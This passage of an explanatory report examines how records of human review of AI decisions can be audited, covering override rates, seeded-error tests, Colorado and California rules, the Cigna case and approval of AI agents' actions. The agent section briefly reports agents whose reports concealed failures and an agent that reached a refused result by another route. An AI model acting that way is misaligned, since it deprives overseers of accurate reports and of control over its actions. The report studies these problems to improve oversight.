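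Reviewers may also agree with a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation that fits the results is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if a released defendant caused trouble. A log would record the same agreement whether a judge found the algorithm convincing or only wanted that protection.

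### Newer studies with richer records

Recent research has used records of what people knew and said, not just counts of their overrides. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed records from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to reduce to numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Neither pattern would have been visible from the average value of human review.

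*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) combined college advisers' meeting notes with data on their students to test whether the advisers used facts that an algorithm lacked, such as a student's interests or personal struggles. In the housing case, too, the useful fact was written down, in a letter. An office that wants to show the value of its reviewers' local knowledge therefore has to ask them to write some of it down.

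The fullest records are transcripts. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If a caseworker ignores a mid-range score and happens to reach the same conclusion, an ordinary log would show agreement with the AI, whereas the transcript would show that the AI had no part in the decision.

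### Human judgment outside the log in Poland

A very low override rate suggests that people have handed their decisions to the machine, but it doesn't show how many of them have ever overridden it. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the system's result in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

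The paper also includes interviews with counsellors and unemployed people, which show much human judgment elsewhere in the process. The score depended on 24 questions, 16 of which the counsellor filled in after an interview. The unemployed person could not see the list of possible answers or check what the counsellor had ticked. The list had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" when the problem seemed to be the lack of an address.

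An auditor who reran the algorithm on the stored answers would get the same group and conclude that the system had worked correctly. If there was an error, it happened when the counsellor recorded a conversation as a ticked box. An audit trail for such a system has to include the original statement or document as well as the coded input.

Interview times raise further doubts. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how well frontline staff oversee it.

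Catalan prison staff likewise supply many of the inputs to RisCanvi, the tool they use to assess the risk of reoffending. The full version has 43 items, and staff base their entries on interviews. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says that the staff who validate the results agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. This may mean that validators defer to the algorithm, or that the algorithm largely reflects what their colleagues already think. The agreement rate cannot show which explanation is correct, and AlgorithmWatch reports that nobody outside the administration had audited the system in its first eleven years.

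### How logging changes what reviewers do

The Polish software may have discouraged overrides. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a result but not to accept one, and a highlighted message reminded them that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it.

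No job centre used the software without the message and the justification, so the number of overrides these prevented is unknown. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people flagged fewer errors when they had to type a correction, which supports the idea that extra effort matters. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* argues more generally that an institution can make it harder for people to depart from a machine's recommendation by requiring them to justify themselves only when they do.

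To record reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, an organization could ask reviewers for a reason in a random tenth of all cases, before they choose to accept or override. This would treat both choices equally and, at 20 seconds per reason, take less than a day. Requiring a reason for every acceptance would take about 56 hours, or seven and a half working days, for 10,000 acceptances, and reviewers would probably soon paste in a standard phrase. None of these studies tested eitherKind of request or compared reviewers who knew about the logging with reviewers who did not, so it remains unproven that a record makes people more careful.

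### Privacy and workplace surveillance

An audit trail with all ten fields contains a lot of personal information. The applicant's letter may mention an illness or a divorce, and the log would keep it available to people who had no part in her case. Currie and Stewart include surveillance and the loss of human discretion among the main concerns about automated welfare in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*. The Regulatory Review suggests restricted access, redaction or structured summaries, as long as an auditor can still trace and verify the evidence. Redaction has limits here, because an auditor who cannot read the part about back pay cannot tell that the refusal was wrong.

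An audit trail would also let an employer see which documents each reviewer opens, how long they spend on each and how often they disagree with the machine. A manager could easily turn these measures into targets, and reviewers would then have reason to keep files open longer than necessary or override a few recommendations each day to meet them. This would make the records less useful as evidence when the office relied on them most.

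An office can reduce these drawbacks by recording basic fields for every case and collecting more intrusive ones, such as screen recordings, only for a random sample. The basic fields should cover every case because *ComplianceAtlas* treats logs that cover only a sample as a gap. The office could also give auditors each reviewer's times while showing managers only team totals, although managers would then find it harder to help a reviewer who is struggling.

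### What the human record adds to the AI's log

An auditor can rerun the AI on a stored application with and without the back pay to see whether removing it changes the refusal to an approval. She can't rerun the reviewer's decision this way, and he may not remember why he accepted a particular recommendation when he reviewed 300 that day.

The human record makes up for this if it pairs each AI output with the final decision and an auditor can obtain the right answers independently. Suppose she draws 1,000 of reviewer A's files at random and has experts decide them without seeing the AI's answer or A's. She would expect to find about 50 AI mistakes, of which A corrected 20 or 21, and nine or ten correct recommendations that A overrode. She could then estimate both the catch rate and the false override rate, though 50 mistakes are too few for a precise catch rate.

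An AI-only log would have let her estimate the AI's error rate, but it would have contained nothing about the review. If the office had kept only final decisions, she would have found about 39 mistakes but could not have told whether the reviewers had helped. With the paired record, she can also find cases where a person had information that the model lacked, which rerunning the model would not reveal.

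Testing whether the decisions were correct still requires answers from outside the log, obtained by having experts re-examine cases or by planting known errors. Without those answers, an office can use its record of human review to identify who approved each decision, which it could not do from a log of the AI alone, but the record does not make the decisions any easier to test.

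## How auditors, regulators and courts use records of human review

Auditors of company accounts have for decades had to work out whether a manager who signs off on someone else's figures has really checked them. Their methods suit human review of AI decisions because they can test which errors a reviewer catches as well as what the reviewer signs. Regulators and courts often use records of this review more narrowly, to decide whether a person took a real part in a decision.

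### How auditors test a review control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on internal control over financial reporting, AS 2201, ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. The table applies them, from weakest to strongest, to the housing refusal that took nine seconds.

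| Test | What the auditor does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the reviewer how he checks files | He says he reads every attachment |
| Observation | Watches him work for a morning | He reads them while she is there |
| Inspection | Examines the log, the file and the notice | He accepted after nine seconds and never opened the letter |
| Re-performance | Carries out the review herself from the same file | The third month included back pay, so the refusal is wrong |

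Under the standard, inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control works. Auditors must also consider the control's design and operation separately. If the reviewer's screen had no link to the applicant's letter, the design would be at fault, because even a diligent reviewer would miss the back pay. In the housing case, the fault was in the operation, because the link was there and the reviewer didn't click on it.

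A signature is weak evidence for much the same reason as the reviewer's own account. The PCAOB's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (2013) discusses management review controls. In a typical one, a manager compares each month's spending with the budget and investigates anything odd. According to the alert, a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that such a control is effective. An auditor also has to find out what the manager expected to see, how large a difference would have prompted questions, and how the manager resolved the differences that did.

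The same approach would work at the benefits office. The auditor could ask the reviewer when he opens attachments, and he might say he does so whenever one month's pay is at least 25% above the others. The housing applicant's pay in the third month was 59% above the other two. If the auditor found 40 files like that applicant's that he had accepted without opening any attachments, she would know he wasn't following his own procedure, even before checking whether any of the applicants were eligible.

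Re-performance is stronger evidence, but a small sample can still mislead. Suppose the office's reviewers accept everything, so 5% of final decisions are wrong. An auditor who re-decides 25 files chosen at random has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no errors, in which case the reviewers will appear to have done their job.

Financial auditors also tolerate some mistakes that a benefits office shouldn't. They mainly check whether errors are large enough to mislead investors, and an overstatement in one place can offset an understatement in another. In a benefits office, wrongly paying one applicant doesn't make up for wrongly refusing another.

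COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies, publishes the framework that most listed American companies use to assess their internal controls. In February 2026 it issued guidance on controls over generative AI. COSO's general framework distinguishes control activities, which prevent or detect errors, from monitoring, which checks whether the controls still work. A human reviewer's check is a control activity, so an office that never tests whether the reviewer catches errors has a control but doesn't monitor it. With generative AI, this testing needs to be repeated because a supplier's update can change the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

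### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors in their queue. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener whether he spotted it and records the result. Managers can use these records to measure performance, and screeners get feedback on a task in which most of them will never see a real bomb.

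A benefits office could test its reviewers with old files for which experts have confirmed the correct answers. It would change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation to each file and return the files to the queue. Its software would have to stop decisions on these files from reaching real applicants. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests.

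Suppose reviewers catch 82 of 200 seeded errors, or 41%. The standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 48%. That rules out the idea that reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes, at least of the kinds tested, but 200 errors are too few to detect small improvements. If the office changed its screens and reviewers caught 100 of the next 200, the rise from 41% to 50% could still be due to chance.

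The test is even less informative about individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see 20 of the 200 errors. One who caught eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to just over 60%, so it would be unfair to discipline him on that evidence.

A perfect score doesn't prove that reviewers catch every error. If they missed 5% of errors on average, they would have only a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰), so catching all 60 supports the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that they miss less than about 5%. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation, right or wrong, would also get a perfect score.

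The office therefore has to test reviewers on correct recommendations too. When the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 41% of those errors, review reduces mistakes only if reviewers wrongly override less than about 2.2% of correct recommendations. To show this with 95% confidence, the office would need to test reviewers on about 140 correct recommendations without their wrongly changing any, or on a larger number if they wrongly change a few.

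The result depends heavily on which errors the office seeds. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught misspelt figures far more often than mistakes about the reporting rules, so an office could raise its score by seeding its queue with typing errors. The auditor should therefore choose the errors herself, preferably matching the mix of errors that past appeals and re-performance have uncovered.

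Seeding can also make reviewers look better by making errors more common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Adding 200 seeded errors to the benefits office's 10,000 files would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 6.9%, which probably matters little. If the AI erred in only 1% of cases, the same 200 would almost triple the share, to 2.9%, and reviewers could easily catch a larger share of errors in the test than in ordinary work. Spreading the seeded errors over more files would reduce this problem.

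A projected image tests only the person watching the screen, while an undercover tester can test the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The equivalent for a benefits office would be to send in a letter about back pay from a fictitious applicant and wait for the result. This would also show whether the letter reached the reviewer's screen and whether his override changed the notice.

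### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

The two American states with rules taking effect on 1 January 2027 do not ask deployers what share of AI errors their reviewers catch. Under Colorado's law, evidence about human review serves partly to determine whether the law covers a decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must give notice that it uses the system. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer must also explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. These duties do not apply to an employer rejecting a candidate if its recruiter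 actually ignored the AI's score.

Employers therefore have a reason to say that their recruiters decide for themselves. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two standards for testing that claim. Under both, an AI system's output would be presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, was consistent with the outcome, and either was seen by the decision-maker or filtered what the decision-maker saw. The standards differed on how large a part the output could play before the law applied and on what evidence could rebut the presumption.

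Standard 1 exempted a factor only if it was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 could exempt any factor that wasn't substantial, for example because other information played a significantly larger role. The department chose Standard 2 for the interim draft of 6 October.

The attorney general adopted a final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes its main provisions. In the quoted text, the presumption applies once an output such as a score or ranking exists and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The score and the decision apparently no longer have to agree.

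| | August, Standard 1 | August, Standard 2 | Adopted text, as Staney reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the presumption | The decision-maker sees the output, or it filters the information, and the outcome is consistent with it | The same | The deployer reviews the output before or during the decision |
| Evidence that can rebut it | A judgment recorded before the output was available; the output was never seen; a decision that departs from it; a fixed criterion such as a grade cut-off | Independent review of substantial other information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority; subject knowledge | Independent review of substantial other information; enough time; authority; subject knowledge; a decision that departs from the output |

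The added time requirement is important because an employer could meet the other conditions of August's Standard 2 by pointing to a qualified recruiter and a thick file. The employer now also needs evidence that the recruiter had time to read the file, which an office that gives reviewers 90 seconds per file might struggle to provide.

In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The law presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as writing that saying "a human made the final call" is "not, by itself, a rebuttal."

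A successful rebuttal shows only that the AI's part in one decision was small enough for the law not to apply. A recruiter can meet that standard and still make a poor decision from the work samples.

### The record of a second look

Colorado's law lets people who receive an unfavourable decision ask for "meaningful human review". The statute defines this as review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, understands the system's purpose, limits and main factors, considers the relevant primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, whereas the EU AI Act's minimum for automatic logs is six months.

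The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* listed what the record of such a review should contain:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the affected person sent;
- the reviewer's access to information about the system's intended use, limits, inputs and main factors;
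- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, with a written justification.

The records described in the draft would have given an auditor most of the information needed to identify the reviewer and follow the decision. But the list of available evidence would have included the housing applicant's letter even if nobody had opened it. The draft did not call for a log of what the reviewer looked at or what happened afterwards.

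The draft was stricter about who could do the review. Where feasible, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or report to the person who did. Senior managers should not steer the result, and AI could not assist with the review. According to Staney, the adopted rules still ban AI assistance and include deadlines of 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review.

The draft also distinguished between reviewing the software and reviewing the case. In one example, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because the system counted violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Rerunning the software would not help because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit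 score was below the threshold.

The second example is reasonable if the credit score is right. But if the housing office reviewed its refusals the same way, the reviewer could confirm that the software had correctly calculated an average of £1,733 and that this was above the limit, and the applicant would be refused again. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of review took place. Under the draft, the deployer had to tell the affected person this too, and give reasons specific to the evidence.

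### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

As of 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, but a court order prevents the state from enforcing it for now.

The order comes from a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April 2026 over the statute that the new one replaces (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the attorney general agreed on 27 April, before the replacement was enacted, to suspend enforcement. Staney reports that the suspension continues until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge.

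Even without the suspension, a rejected candidate who suspected that the human review took only nine seconds could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Businesses also get 60 days to fix a violation. The records will therefore be tested mainly if the attorney general asks for them, and until then they will be read mostly by the deployers' own lawyers.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

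Business groups objected most strongly to the presumption that agreement with the AI suggests dependence on it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate system would trigger the presumption every time. Crenshaw warned that the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have people review decisions.

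The first part of this objection is sound. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95% of cases, so agreement is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer judged the cases independently. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and a reviewer who examined the cases properly can usually produce some. The adopted text appears to extend the presumption to every output the deployer reviews, whether or not the reviewer agreed with it, which is probably not the remedy the Chamber wanted.

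Crenshaw also objected that the draft's standards for human review were too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That summary omits much of the statute's definition, including the duty to consider primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the AI's output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective indicators of meaningful involvement, such as authority to consider other factors and reject a recommendation. The nine-second reviewer has that authority, so an indicator would be more useful if it recorded whether reviewers exercise it.

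Other objections concerned cost and timing. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, complained that businesses might have as little as two months to build a review function with qualified staff, training, access to primary evidence and documentation. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups objected to the timetable again at the hearing on 26 October and raised possible conflicts with existing laws. The complaint about time is plausible, because in two months an organisation that has never recorded how its reviewers work could produce forms but would struggle to find out whether the reviews are any good.

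EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging the state to strengthen the rules, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. In a comment published by Contestability, Thornhill argued that a right to review must allow people to identify the grounds of a decision and find out what may be wrong with them, and that an invitation to appeal is not enough. The housing applicant, for instance, could do little with a notice that read "income above limit". If it read "average income £1,733, including £2,300 in the third month", she would see the mistake at once.

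### Overrides as evidence of independence

Under the adopted rules, a decision that departs from the AI's output counts as evidence against the AI's influence. The August draft included a similar idea about appeals, that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Both could reward unjustified overrides. For example, a reviewer who made the results worse by overriding 300 of 10,000 recommendations at random would generate 300 pieces of favourable evidence.

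The temptation to contradict the system just to look independent is probably modest in any single decision. An employer that rejects a strong candidate for this reason loses the candidate and avoids only some notices and a possible review, and only for that decision. To escape the law entirely, the employer would have to contradict the system nearly every time, which would defeat the purpose of buying it.

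Records of human review are more likely to mislead when someone combines them into a single figure. A company could tell a regulator that its recruiters override the system in 3% of cases and present this as proof that the recruiters use their own judgment.

Overriding the AI can also leave the affected person with less protection. Suppose the AI recommends a candidate for interview and a recruiter rejects her on a whim. The employer can cite the override as evidence that the AI had no material influence, so she might lose the explanation and human review that a candidate rejected on the AI's advice would receive. If the AI is usually right, she is more likely than the other candidate to have been wrongly rejected.

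Reviewers who disagree with the software are not always judging independently. A recruiter who dislikes it and marks down everyone it rates highly is still strongly influenced by its scores.

Standard 1 in the August draft included a better form of evidence, a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before the AI's output was available. This record is equally useful as evidence whether or not the reviewer ends up agreeing with the AI, so it gives nobody a reason to override. A deployer could probably still offer it as proof of independent review. The deployer could also offer the results of a seeded test, but these would describe its reviewers in general, not what one of them did in a particular case.

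### California's three-part test

California's new regulations start from the opposite end. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, they apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
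- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Colorado's example describes a hiring manager who interviews candidates and reads their work. If she also understood the system's scores, her review would take the system outside California's rules. Colorado's law would cover the same case by default, and she would need evidence to exclude it. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that Colorado's threshold is "significantly lower" and asked the state to tighten it. A recruiter who sees only the score and clicks "reject" fails California's second condition, so both states would cover that decision.

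Under California's test, a reviewer who analyses the file and accepts the AI's answer is as involved as one who overrides it. The second condition is the hardest to prove because it concerns what the reviewer did, while training records and a job description can establish most of the other two. A business with poor logs may not be able to tell whether its decisions fall under the regulations.

When the regulations apply, the business must offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it, with some exceptions. California therefore gives the stronger right to fewer people. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, applicants can lose the guarantee of a later human review if a person properly reviewed the original decision.

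### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Journalists have already used time records to show that some reviews could not have been careful. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examined PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. Software checked each test or procedure on a claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. It sent mismatches to the company's doctors, who signed off on the denials in batches.

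Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that the doctors just clicked and submitted, and could process 50 claims in ten seconds.

Each denial carried a doctor's name, so an auditor who checked only signatures would have found nothing wrong. The number of denials and the time spent on them showed that nobody had read the patients' records, since 1.2 seconds is too short to read one. Such a log is strongest as evidence when the recorded times are too short for any plausible review.

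The records did not establish how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna disputed the report and said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI, sped up payments to doctors, and affected only claims for care patients had already received. If the list of diagnoses was sound, most denials may have followed the terms of the insurance. To find out, someone would have to decide a sample of the claims again using the medical records.

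In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a doctor, but that an algorithm had made it instead. In 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. However, a doctor's name on the denial was not enough to end the case.

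Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and maintained that its staff had made the decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Like a Colorado employer that cannot rebut the presumption, Uber lost on this point because it lacked convincing evidence of what its staff had done.

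### How jurors treat a record of the AI's findings

A log can also count against an individual reviewer. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether it had found the problem. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

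| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants considered the radiologist considerably more at fault when the record showed that the AI had been right. When it showed that the AI had also been wrong, blame differed only slightly from the first row, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants who also learned that the AI often raised false alarms were more sympathetic to the radiologist who had overruled it, and this effect was clear in the brain-bleed case.

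Jurors in a real trial would see only the override that went wrong. If 95 of a careful reviewer's 300 overrides are wrong, only those 95 can lead to a lawsuit in which the log shows that the AI was correct. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to accept recommendations he doubts, because jurors judge a reviewer who followed a wrong recommendation no more harshly than one who had no AI. The audit trail could therefore increase reviewers' automation bias.

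Participants read a short scenario and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear expert witnesses, so the percentages would probably differ in court. The experiment also didn't study how radiologists behave when they expect such verdicts. Still, it suggests that an organisation should keep statistics on the AI's false alarms and its reviewers' successful overrides, so that a reviewer can give a court evidence from beyond the single case.

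### What assurance each use can support

Auditors give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as that a control operated effectively during the year. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. Few records of human review could support reasonable assurance without further testing.

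| Evidence | Conclusion it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and times | A named person approved the decision; some reviews were too short to be real | Whether the longer reviews were careful |
| Re-performance of random files | The share of final decisions that are wrong, within a margin of error | The catch rate, unless the sample contains many AI mistakes |
| Seeded errors and correct files | How well reviewers catch the kinds of error tested, and how often they spoil correct outputs | Other kinds of error, and faults elsewhere in the process |
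| Evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption | The AI played a small enough part in one decision | Whether the decision was right |
| A log in a lawsuit over one case | What the AI and the reviewer each concluded | How good either of them usually is |

An auditor would need both the second and third kinds of evidence to give reasonable assurance that the benefits office's review reduces mistakes, and would have to repeat the work after any important change to the software. A regulator that only wants to identify the worst offenders can start with the times, which take almost no effort to check.

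### Whether audits improve later decisions

No trial appears to have tested whether auditing human review of AI makes later decisions better. The closest evidence comes from medicine and accounting.

The Cochrane review *Audit and Feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2012) examined 140 trials in which health professionals received a summary of their own performance. The share of professionals who followed recommended practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points, but a quarter of the comparisons found a gain of half a point or less, and another quarter found a gain of at least 16 points. Feedback worked better when performance was poor to begin with, when it was given more than once, and when it included explicit targets and a plan. If the benefits office's catch rate rose by a similar amount, the office would correct about 20 more of its 500 mistakes, which might justify a cheap test but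 not an expensive one.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox found that audit firms which inspectors criticised more for poor testing of clients' controls later issued more adverse opinions on controls. This is encouraging because it suggests that the auditors became stricter after inspectors began reviewing their work. But the firms faced a regulator that could penalise them, and they were not randomly selected for inspection.

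A trial with human reviewers would be fairly simple to run. An organisation could randomly assign half its reviewers to regular seeded tests with feedback, leave the rest as they are, and later have experts re-decide a sample of both groups' ordinary files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 41% to 51%, each group's sample would need to contain about 390 AI mistakes, and more if reviewers differ greatly. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the experts would have to re-decide roughly 15,600 files across both groups.

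## Can human review keep up with AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by searching files, running code and sending messages. The housing reviewer had one recommendation to judge, but an agent handling the same application might fetch the payroll records, summarise the applicant's letter, calculate her average income, draft the notice and send it. To keep a person in control, the office could make the agent pause for approval before certain steps. But a reviewer can easily approve a step without knowing what the earlier ones did, and agents can produce requests faster than people can read them.

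### Approving a step without seeing the whole

Suppose the agent summarises the applicant's letter as "employer confirms pay" and leaves out the back pay. Three steps later, it asks the reviewer to approve sending her the notice. The address is right and the notice matches the calculation, so the reviewer can find the mistake only by checking the letter.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an action that looks acceptable by itself completes something the user has forbidden. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

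They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
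| The same facts, with the combined effect of the linked steps in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Extra information accounted for most of the improvement. The combined statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two screens.

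The volunteers also refused more safe requests as the screens improved. By the formula *f*/(*c* + *f*), review with any of the four screens reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if at least about 15% of requests are unsafe. The real share is probably much lower. But review could still be worthwhile, because wrongly refusing a step may cause only a short delay, while nobody can take back invoices that an auditor has already read.

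Reviewers often rely on the agent's own account of its work. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents as they worked, and one described glancing over the steps to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A clearer presentation doesn't necessarily solve this. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display of an agent's steps, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

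Refusing a step may not stop an agent from reaching the same result. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the intended limit.

### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The checks would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the number of actions doubled, the company would need another 42 reviewers. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' last screen took 33 seconds per check and approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Even at that speed, the company's checks would fill 11 or 12 shifts.

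If the company reviewed a random 5% of the actions, the review would take about 17 hours of work a day, and nobody would check the other 9,500 actions. If 20 of the day's actions were harmful, the sample would contain one of them on average, and on about 36% of days it would contain none.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, heard similar concerns at three workshops with more than 250 participants in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines these discussions with a review of 87 papers. The barriers it lists include "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts", the cost of keeping a person in the loop, and the difficulty of hiring and training qualified staff. How often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks remain open questions. The report collects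 expert opinion and doesn't measure how much work a reviewer can handle.

Many organisations have limited the problem by keeping agents' tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 actions a day, the difference would be 32 hours of review a day, so a company can't work out how many reviewers it needs from an agent's accuracy alone.

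### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how people approve agents' actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

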